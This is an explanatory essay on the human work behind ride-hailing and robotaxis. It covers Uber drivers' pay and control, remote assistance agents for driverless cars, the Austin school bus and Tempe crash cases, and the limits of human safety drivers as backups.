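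Drivers also step in when the software fails. Tall buildings and tunnels can weaken a GPS signal, so drivers and passengers phone each other to find the right corner. Karn and Hutson describe a case in which the app started a trip by itself because GPS placed the driver and passenger close together. By the time they met, the app had counted 20 minutes of trip time.

The software counted refusals the same way even when the driver had a good reason. Some women drivers told Lee and colleagues that they turned down male passengers without profile pictures at night because they worried about their own safety. Drivers sometimes emailed the company to explain a refusal, but often got no answer.

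Drivers also look after passengers. Kaplan and colleagues include managing conflicts between strangers in shared rides in drivers' work. Rosenblat and Stark describe drivers offering water and phone chargers, and trying to guess whether a passenger wants to talk. Drivers returned lost property as well. Uber told them not to ask passengers for payment for this, though some received a small fee.

Help for disabled passengers is the least certain part of a human-driven ride. A driver can provide it, but whether the passenger gets it may depend on which driver accepts the trip. When passengers sued Uber for allegedly discriminating against blind and disabled people, the company argued that it was a technology company and so wasn't covered by the Americans with Disabilities Act in the way taxi companies are.

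### Working at the offered price

Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing there, starting in London, and began setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studies the change using records that 258 drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

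| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for requests | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only pick-ups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after, but they don't deduct fuel, insurance or repairs. Pay fell by about 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't, so longer waits seem to explain most of the drop. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are working while they are logged in and available. Uber still pays only for the drive to the pick-up and the trip, so having more drivers waiting costs the company little.

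Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the researchers say Uber's share of fares rose to 29%, while Uber says its average share has been stable for years. Both can be right, because a median can differ from a mean. If Uber takes 3%, 29%, 29%, 29% and 35% of five fares, its median share is 29% but its mean share is 25%. On some actual trips, Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which lowers the mean. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, so a stable mean across trips doesn't imply a stable share of total fares. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount left after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of trip time.

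They do not claim that the algorithm caused the fall in pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. The participants volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

The researchers' claim that pay became much harder to predict is weaker. They trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a score for which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. Models trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips from 2023. But models trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on the same trips, and most of the models trained on data from 2016 to 2020 did fairly well on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had made knowledge of past pay useless, the models trained on older data should have failed too. The 2022 result may be due as much to that year's data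 or the models as to how hard pay was for a driver to predict.

American figures also depend on what one counts. *FairFare* (2025) collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. The average passenger paid $24.71, of which the driver received $13.60 plus a $2.82 tip, and fees took 30%. Uber says its American share is around 20% after insurance. It puts insurance at 31% of the average fare in California and 14% in Colorado. Separating insurance from Uber's income is reasonable when judging the company's profits, but a driver's own pay and expenses determine whether a trip is worth taking.

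### Whether the driver is in control

A rideshare driver is in the loop and steers the car, but she has much less control over the rest of the job. One driver in Lee and colleagues' study also drove a taxi and preferred the taxi company's system, which showed him all the open requests and let him choose. Rideshare software instead chooses one trip to offer the driver, who can accept or refuse it.

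Being able to refuse a ride is also more useful if the driver knows where it goes and how much it pays. The drivers Rosenblat and Stark studied saw neither before accepting. Hiding the destination can stop drivers from avoiding certain neighborhoods, but it also meant a driver might travel 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. Uber told the BBC that all drivers now see their potential earnings before they decide, which is an improvement.

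Pressure to accept requests can make a driver's choice less meaningful. In 2015, Uber expected drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests. Some could get a guaranteed hourly wage, typically if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Under those terms, a driver can decline at most one request in ten, so at least 90% of her responses match those of a device that accepts every request. She also has something close to a scheduled shift, though she can choose whether to sign up for it.

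Uber's main reply is that drivers decide whether and when to work. A spokesperson told TaxiPoint that drivers choose the service because it offers "total flexibility on when they work" and full transparency about the trips they accept. The interviews partly support this. The drivers Karn and Hutson interviewed valued choosing their own hours, and most of those Lee and colleagues interviewed were satisfied with their control over assignments. Lee and colleagues suggest that freedom over hours makes up for drivers having little say in which trips they get.

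That trade is probably better for part-time drivers, who made up nearly all of that sample. A student can stay home when pay is low, but someone who relies on the app to pay rent has to work when passengers want rides. At a workshop Binns and colleagues held with British drivers, one driver said they had agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option.

Drivers find ways around the software. Uber and Lyft both let drivers name a destination, such as home, and get trips in that direction. Karn and Hutson report that some drivers set the airport as their destination on weekday mornings to attract long, well-paid trips from the suburbs, until the companies changed the matching and pay rules. Others ran several apps at once and took the first offer. The companies responded with bigger bonuses for completing many trips on one app, and some drivers who earned these bonuses still felt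 manipulated.

Uber once let drivers in California set their own prices as a multiple of the standard fare, but later withdrew the feature. According to Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, 80% of riders matched with a driver charging more than the standard fare declined and didn't request another Uber ride. This figure comes from the company that wanted to end the experiment, but a driver who raises her price alone plausibly loses customers to those who don't. She would have more power if other drivers raised theirs too.

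Refusing a trip also has little effect unless many drivers do it. One refusal delays the match by a few seconds, but twelve in a row keep a rider waiting for about two minutes, and many riders cancel by then, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If enough drivers refuse a kind of trip, the company has to pay more for it or lose the business. But each driver has only a few seconds to answer and doesn't know what the others have decided, while the company records every refusal.

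## The driverless ride: what runs without people and what people still do

A robotaxi has no driver who might refuse a trip, but people still respond remotely to some of its driving system's requests for guidance, and others charge, clean and recover the cars.

### How the car drives itself

The driving system repeats four steps many times a second. It perceives the scene by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of what is nearby, such as a cyclist, a parked van and a red light. It predicts where everything that moves is likely to go in the next few seconds. It then plans a path that fits those predictions and the traffic rules, and acts by steering, braking or accelerating.

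A mistake at one step carries over into the next. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an example. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do next. Waymo also programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new software, a car could stop correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights, wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the lights were still flashing. Perception and steering seem to have worked. The plan would have suited a bus trying to leave, but this one was letting children on or off.

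### A request for help, step by step

When the software can't work out what is happening around the vehicle or how to get past it, the system can request help from a person. Seven companies described how this works in letters to US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the help that Aurora's driverless trucks receive to the advice a dispatcher gives a human trucker. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents see a car only when the car sends a request.

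Suppose a moving van is blocking a Waymo's lane, and the software can't determine whether it is about to leave. The system sends a request, and Waymo's software assigns it to an available human agent certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's letter, the system may send a request even when it could proceed confidently, as an extra check.

The driving system stays in control while it waits for an answer. Depending on the scene, the car may keep moving, slow down or stand still. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges. If the truck pulls away in the meantime, the question no longer matters. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers.

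If the question is still open, the agent looks at the scene and replies. In simple cases, the agent checks whether anyone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

The driving system then checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. The agent then returns to a shared pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

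Some requests are for permission as well as information. A Motional car can send a plan for an agent to approve, and May Mobility's agents can approve maneuvers outside the car's pre-approved behavior. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if a person agrees, except that the driving system can still block the action after a person approves it.

If nobody answers, the car should make a safe stop. Aurora gives the example of a truck pulling off the freeway. When Motional's agents can't solve a problem remotely, the company may send field staff to the car.

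### Driving from a distance

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the car over a network connection. Network delay is much more serious here than in remote assistance, because the driver sees a delayed picture and the car receives each command late. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, the delay adds half a second to the person's reaction time. A car going 25 mph travels about 18 feet in that half second.

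If the remote person had to brake, that could determine whether the car hit a pedestrian. It matters much less if the person only has to identify a parked truck, because the car's system is still watching for pedestrians and can brake by itself.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, no research or federal standard gives a comparable limit for remote assistance. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300.

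Markey's staff also criticize Waymo for being the only one of the seven to use agents overseas. Their objection about delay is fairly weak, since the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent spends on a question. Their point about driver's licenses is stronger. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licenses, so they haven't had to pass an American driving test. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules.

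The letters from Waymo, Zoox (a robotaxi company owned by Amazon) and Tesla describe three somewhat different arrangements.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a session | A request from the driving system | A request from the driving system | A request from the driving system or a passenger |
| What agents do between requests | Wait in a pool; they don't monitor cars | Monitor the fleet | Monitor a queue of requests |
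| What they can send | Answers and suggested paths | Assessments of the scene and suggested paths | Advice, path changes, new destinations, short nudges forward or back, and system reboots |
| Remote driving | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | No | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | United States | Austin and Palo Alto |

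Zoox says its agents are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. But by many writers' definitions, people who monitor a fleet and can offer guidance may already be "on the loop."

Tesla lets an agent take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, every other option has failed, and the driving system grants access. Tesla says this allows an agent to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This is reasonable, since a car stuck across a lane is also a hazard. But it also makes it more important to know how often agents take direct control, and Tesla hasn't said.

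Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for getting a stopped car off a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. An agent using it would be doing more than giving advice, but Waymo allows this in a much narrower range of situations than Tesla does.

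### How much help 70 agents can give

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Each week those vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles. These figures are enough to calculate the most help the agents could have given.

- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours
- 11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 trips = about 106 seconds per trip
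- 11,760 hours ÷ 4,000,000 miles = about 10.6 seconds per mile

The cars drove about ten miles per trip, including miles without a passenger. At an average of 20 mph, ten miles take half an hour, so agents could have been involved for at most about 6% of the driving time. Waymo has about 43 cars for every agent, so it can't have a remote driver for each car.

The true figure must be lower, because the calculation assumes that every agent is helping a car every second. Some of the 70 agents deal with collisions, and others spend time checking for dirty seats. A company also needs some agents to be free, or cars would have to wait for help. If agents spent a fifth of their time on driving questions, the average would fall to about 21 seconds per trip.

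Even an exact average wouldn't show how agents' time was spread across trips. It could come from a 21-second question on every trip or a three-and-a-half-minute problem on one trip in ten. It also wouldn't show how much the answers mattered, since an agent might spend a minute on a path that the car rejects and two seconds on a reply that sends it into danger.

The 70 agents are those on duty at any one time, a figure some accounts confuse with the number employed. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* says the whole fleet relies on "just 70 people". Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

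The February figures are also getting old. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With 500,000 rides a week and still 70 agents on duty, the ceiling on agent time would drop to about 85 seconds per trip, but Waymo may well have added agents as it grew.

The companies could replace this estimate with a measurement. Markey asked them how often agents help and what proportion of sessions change the car's driving plan. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the data a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests isn't "material" to understanding the system's performance, partly because cars resolve most requests themselves.

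That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to Markey's question about changed plans. Waymo could publish only the requests that a car didn't resolve by itself.

Motional came closest to giving a figure. It says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles. But Motional didn't give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

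### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, while three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo's driving system sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

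This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, including one that followed the Waymo, and nobody crashed. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published the report in March 2026.

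The car did the right thing until the agent answered it. With no agent available, it would presumably have stayed where it was until the bus left. So the agent wasn't needed for safety, but did change what the car did.

Every company in Markey's inquiry said its driving system would reject dangerous advice. In its letter, Waymo describes this safeguard as a check on whether a suggested path is safe in current conditions. This check can stop a car from hitting a cyclist, but it may not help if the road is clear and the danger is a child who hasn't yet stepped into it. The agent was also answering a question of fact, and if the software couldn't reliably tell whether the signals were active, it had little to check the agent's answer against.

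A more cautious design would account for how bad each mistake is. A wrong "yes" delays the car by a few seconds, while a wrong "no" could kill a child. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for one without. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If the software's initial estimate is 50% and agents are right 99% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance to 1%, which is still ten times too high, so the car should wait or ask someone else. These numbers are invented, but they show why one quick answer may not be enough.

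The agent may have misread the scene. Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a U.S. driver's license and whether network delay meant the agent saw an outdated picture, but neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's practice of accepting Philippine licenses applies to its overseas staff. The bus already had its signals on when the Waymo stopped, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, which gives them some reason to answer quickly, but there is no evidence that haste caused this mistake.

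Waymo linked 12 other citations between September and November 2025 to the prediction fault in its software. One release had spread the fault to the whole fleet, and Waymo fixed it by updating all 3,067 vehicles between November 5 and 17. A remote agent's mistake affects fewer cars, but Waymo can't fix it by updating the driving software alone.

Violations continued after the update. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented a total of 23 by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Austin's district asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, but the company refused, a spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving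 a Waymo vehicle* that another Waymo passed an Austin bus on March 25.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but police don't cite every violation.

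Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and points out that Austin's district used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. Human drivers do often pass stopped buses, as several seem to have done on East Oltorf Street. But they also far outnumber Waymos, so a fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

### When the traffic lights went out

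In December 2025 a major power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. The outage caused a surge in these requests that delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

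A backlog can build quickly. If 70 agents each need 20 seconds per answer and have nothing else to do, together they can answer 210 requests a minute. They can keep up with 200 requests a minute, but if 300 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes.

On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. During a blackout, many cars need the same help at once. Stopped cars can also make the road harder to interpret for the cars behind them, which leads to more requests. An average of 106 seconds per trip is almost no guide to the workload during such an hour.

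Waymo has four assistance centers, and if one fails, the company's software moves the work to the others. This protects against losing agents but not against a sudden rise in requests. Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves sessions to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available is a sensible precaution, but cars already in traffic still need somewhere to stop.

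More remote agents wouldn't solve every jam, because they can suggest a way around an obstacle but can't charge a battery. On July 4, 2026, fireworks and heavy traffic disrupted robotaxis in San Francisco. Many ran out of battery in the jams and made them worse, according to Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*. Afterward the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, urged members of Congress to regulate the cars.

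Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, expects similar trouble if Waymo opens in Washington, D.C. She told Colorado Politics (*What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?*, 2026) that the city's motorcades, protests and road closures are the kind of novelty that makes driverless cars freeze. Waymo agreed that the motorcades set the city apart, and said it had driven more than 300,000 autonomous miles there with a trained person behind the wheel. Those miles should help with individual motorcades, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when one motorcade stops dozens of driverless cars at once.

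### At the depot and the roadside

Most of the physical work takes place at depots. Each Waymo depot has about 70 workers, according to Jalopnik, so a single depot has about as many workers as there are remote agents on duty worldwide. The company's letter to Markey lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and facilities managers among the people who support its cars. A Waymo spokesperson told KPBS (*Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, 2026) that the company has its own charging and cleaning site in San Diego and that human specialists still drive some of the cars there.

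*Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) is an interview with an anonymous worker at depots in San Francisco, published in the Bay Area Current, a left-wing magazine openly hostile to Waymo. In Jalopnik's summary, the worker parked the cars in the right spots, recharged them, collected their data and dealt with technical problems. Other workers cleaned vomit and feces from the cars, especially on weekend nights, and once removed two pig heads that a passenger had left on the back seat.

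The worker earned $29 an hour at Transdev, a contractor. Training lasted a week, and handlers learned which depot to go to only two hours before a shift. This is one worker's account and other depots may differ, but the list of tasks matches the company's own. Rideshare drivers do much of the same work between trips without pay, whereas a robotaxi company has to hire someone to do it.

When a car crashes, Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior remote agents in the United States, talks to the police and the passenger and arranges towing. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. A human driver could have moved the car without waiting for directions and gotten out to help the child.

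### What "fully autonomous" means

In its letter, Waymo calls its driving system "fully autonomous", meaning that the system in the car does all the real-time driving and decides whether to follow any advice it receives. A car can meet this definition no matter how often it requests help.

Markey's office judges a car's autonomy by how much help the car needs. It argues that frequent help from agents undermines the companies' claims, even if the agents never touch the controls. It also notes that a car that loses contact with its agents may pull over until the connection returns, and takes this as a sign that the car relies on them.

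A car can stay safe without an agent by pulling over, but that doesn't get the passenger to the destination. In its letter, Waymo mostly defends the claim that its cars are safe without remote help, while Markey's office is also asking whether they can finish their trips without it. Under the working definitions, a trip has a person in the loop only if it can't continue without an agent's answer. The undisclosed figures would show how common such trips are.

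Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* focuses more on who does the driving. He argues that being "in charge" of the driving task doesn't mean performing all of it. An agent who tells the car what color a traffic light is does part of a driver's job, and he says an agent did this before a reported Waymo mishap. When Waymo described an agent's advice as "just one additional input", he replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer.

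The agent in Austin who decided whether the bus had its signals on was doing the same kind of work as a driver recognizing a red light. Both are part of watching the road, which is part of the driving task. Pressing the pedal is a much poorer comparison, because a driver does that continuously and an agent answers one question.

In 2025, an independent audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's program met an industry group's definition of remote assistance. Aurora says it led the work on such definitions within that group. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's agents don't steer its cars, but it can't show whether the industry's definition of remote assistance is the right one.

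Koopman also suggests that a Waymo may revert to SAE level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. That goes too far, because level 2 requires a person to watch the road continuously, which a Waymo agent doesn't do, and the car still avoids collisions by itself. Level 4 isn't a perfect description either when the car is relying on an agent in Michigan to recognize a stop signal. The levels have no category for a car that does all the steering and braking but gets some of its information from a person.

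Koopman's main concern is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. Testing this would require knowing how often the assistants' answers change what a car does, and how often those answers are wrong. Waymo says it logs all interactions between assistants and vehicles and audits them regularly, so it should already have most of the data.

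## Keeping a person as a backup

Some robotaxis carry a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel while the software drives and takes over when needed. Companies test new driving systems this way, and a few also carry paying passengers with a safety driver aboard. Software doesn't get tired and a person can deal with surprises, but how well the combination works depends mostly on how well people can monitor a system when they rarely have to take over.

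### Watching and answering

Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* divides the work people do around automated machines into six roles. An operator continuously controls at least part of the machine's movement, such as the steering. A supervisor watches the automation and steps in when it is about to make a mistake. A decider answers particular questions from the software, while a responder deals with open-ended problems, such as a crash or a stuck car. Standby staff wait to take on another role when needed, and maintainers clean, charge and repair the machine.

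A safety driver is a supervisor, while a remote assistant who tells a car whether a bus has its signals on is a decider. The software prompts a decider when it needs help, but a supervisor has to notice trouble without a prompt, including trouble the software has missed. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag, the mistake won't trigger a request for help, so only a supervisor can catch it.

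That makes supervising the harder job. Someone who responds quickly to an alarm may still be bad at spotting a problem when no alarm sounds, so a company can't test for one skill by measuring the other.

### What a good watcher needs

A safety driver can catch the software's errors before they cause harm. If the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 95% of them, one goes uncorrected only every 20,000 miles. But to catch that many, the driver has to be paying attention, notice each error in time and know how to correct it. The 20,000-mile figure will also be too high if the driver tends to miss errors in the same conditions that lead the software to make them.

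Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can stay attentive while monitoring an automatic system. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She cited experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, puts the limit at 20 to 30 minutes.

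In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a clock hand for occasional double-length jumps and missed more of them as the session went on. They still caught many, so Bainbridge's claim that this kind of monitoring is "humanly impossible" is too strong. A street also gives a backup driver more to look at than a clock face does. But most of what she sees needs no response, and the errors she must catch may be days or weeks apart.

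Even a backup driver who watches the road may not notice what is happening on it. Bainbridge noted that managers often made plant operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Noticing in time depends partly on how well the driver understands the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied people doing a navigation task automated to varying degrees by an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. How much understanding they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely occurred because people process information less actively when a machine is doing the work.

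This result supports the worry about safety drivers, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a car. Choosing a route is a slower decision than braking for a cyclist, and a driver can see much of what she needs to know through the windshield. Still, she has very little time to catch up. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. At 45 mph, a car travels 33 feet in the half second that Cummings gives for a person's nerves and muscles to respond, and understanding the scene takes additional time.

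A safety driver also has to decide whether the car needs her. Suppose it approaches a red light a little faster than she would. The software may be about to brake, or it may not have detected the light. If she waits to find out, she uses up the time she would need to stop, but taking over whenever she is unsure will often interrupt a car that was doing fine. An ordinary driver doesn't have this problem because she knows whether she is about to brake.

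A person kept as a backup may no longer be able to do the work. Bainbridge observed that experienced operators could move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who only monitors may gradually become a beginner again. The backup also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work needs more skill than usual. Cummings notes that a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has handled many failures in the same time.

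A 2025 study, cited in a Bangor University commentary on London's safety drivers, examined doctors who used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the AI was 28.4% before they began using it regularly and 22.4% afterward. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients, but a fall of about a fifth is large.

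Today's safety drivers are probably less likely to lose their ordinary driving skills, since many of them drive their own cars home, but they may get little practice at taking control of a moving car halfway through a turn. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

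The remaining assumption is that the driver and the software fail at different times. To some extent they should, since lidar, for example, works in the dark, and a person can recognize a couch in the road without any training on couches. But conditions such as heavy rain can make driving harder for both. Suppose a driver misses 2% of the software's errors by day and 30% at night. If 90% of the errors happen by day, she misses 4.8% of them overall, or one about every 20,800 miles. If the software also struggles in the dark, so that half its errors happen at night, she misses 16%, or one every 6,250 miles. A company that measured her performance mostly in daylight would greatly underestimate how many errors she misses.

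### When better software makes a worse team

If a driver's attention and skill decline when errors are rare, improving the software can make the driver worse at catching its mistakes. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Early software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between software errors | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of errors the driver catches | 95% | 40% |
| Miles between errors that nobody catches | 20,000 | 16,667 |

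The last row is the number of miles between errors divided by the share of errors the driver misses, so 1,000 ÷ 0.05 and 10,000 ÷ 0.60. The better software makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver misses 60% of them instead of 5%, so the combination is slightly more dangerous.

At 20 mph, the driver would cover 160 miles in an eight-hour shift. She would deal with an error about every six shifts with the early software, but would go more than 60 shifts, or about three months of full-time work, without one with the better software.

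The driver would have to catch half of the better software's errors to match the old safety record. She is still useful if she catches only 40%, because without her an error would go uncaught every 10,000 miles. Once the software errs less than once every 20,000 miles, the combination is safer than the original one even if the driver catches nothing. The difficult period comes before that, when the software is reliable enough to make the driver inattentive but still makes too many errors to drive alone.

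The fall from 95% to 40% is not an estimate, but its direction is better supported. Research on monitoring has found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash.

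| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove normally | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but didn't recognize her as a pedestrian | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second | Was looking down |
| About 1 | Was still holding back | Looked up |
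| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Was slowing the car | Began to steer left |

The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the category changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators regularly encountered such pedestrians and trained for them.

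Uber's engineers included the one-second pause to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator a chance to take control. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research center also found in a track test that the system would avoid the pedestrian or slow the car significantly.

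The software's failures were not independent of the operator's, because Uber had built it to leave some emergencies to her. If she missed one of those, both protections could fail at once.

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds. An account in her name was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB found no sign that fatigue or inexperience played a part.

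An attentive operator might have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. She might not have seen Herzberg as soon as the software did, because the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane.

That is enough time for most people, but with little to spare. Earlier in the same trip, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, she would have had to notice Herzberg almost as soon as the software detected her to stop in time. We can't judge how fast she could be from one takeover, and she may have felt no urgency about the earlier alert. But she was responding to an alert that time, and the system didn't alert her to Herzberg until it was too late.

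Uber had also weakened the human backup. Until the fall of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note what the system did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so Vasquez was not the only one. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash.

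### Who took the blame

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), prosecutors had originally charged her with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. One prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

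Her lawyers disputed this account, saying she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because sending her out without a second employee made an eventual crash inevitable.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when a complex system fails despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

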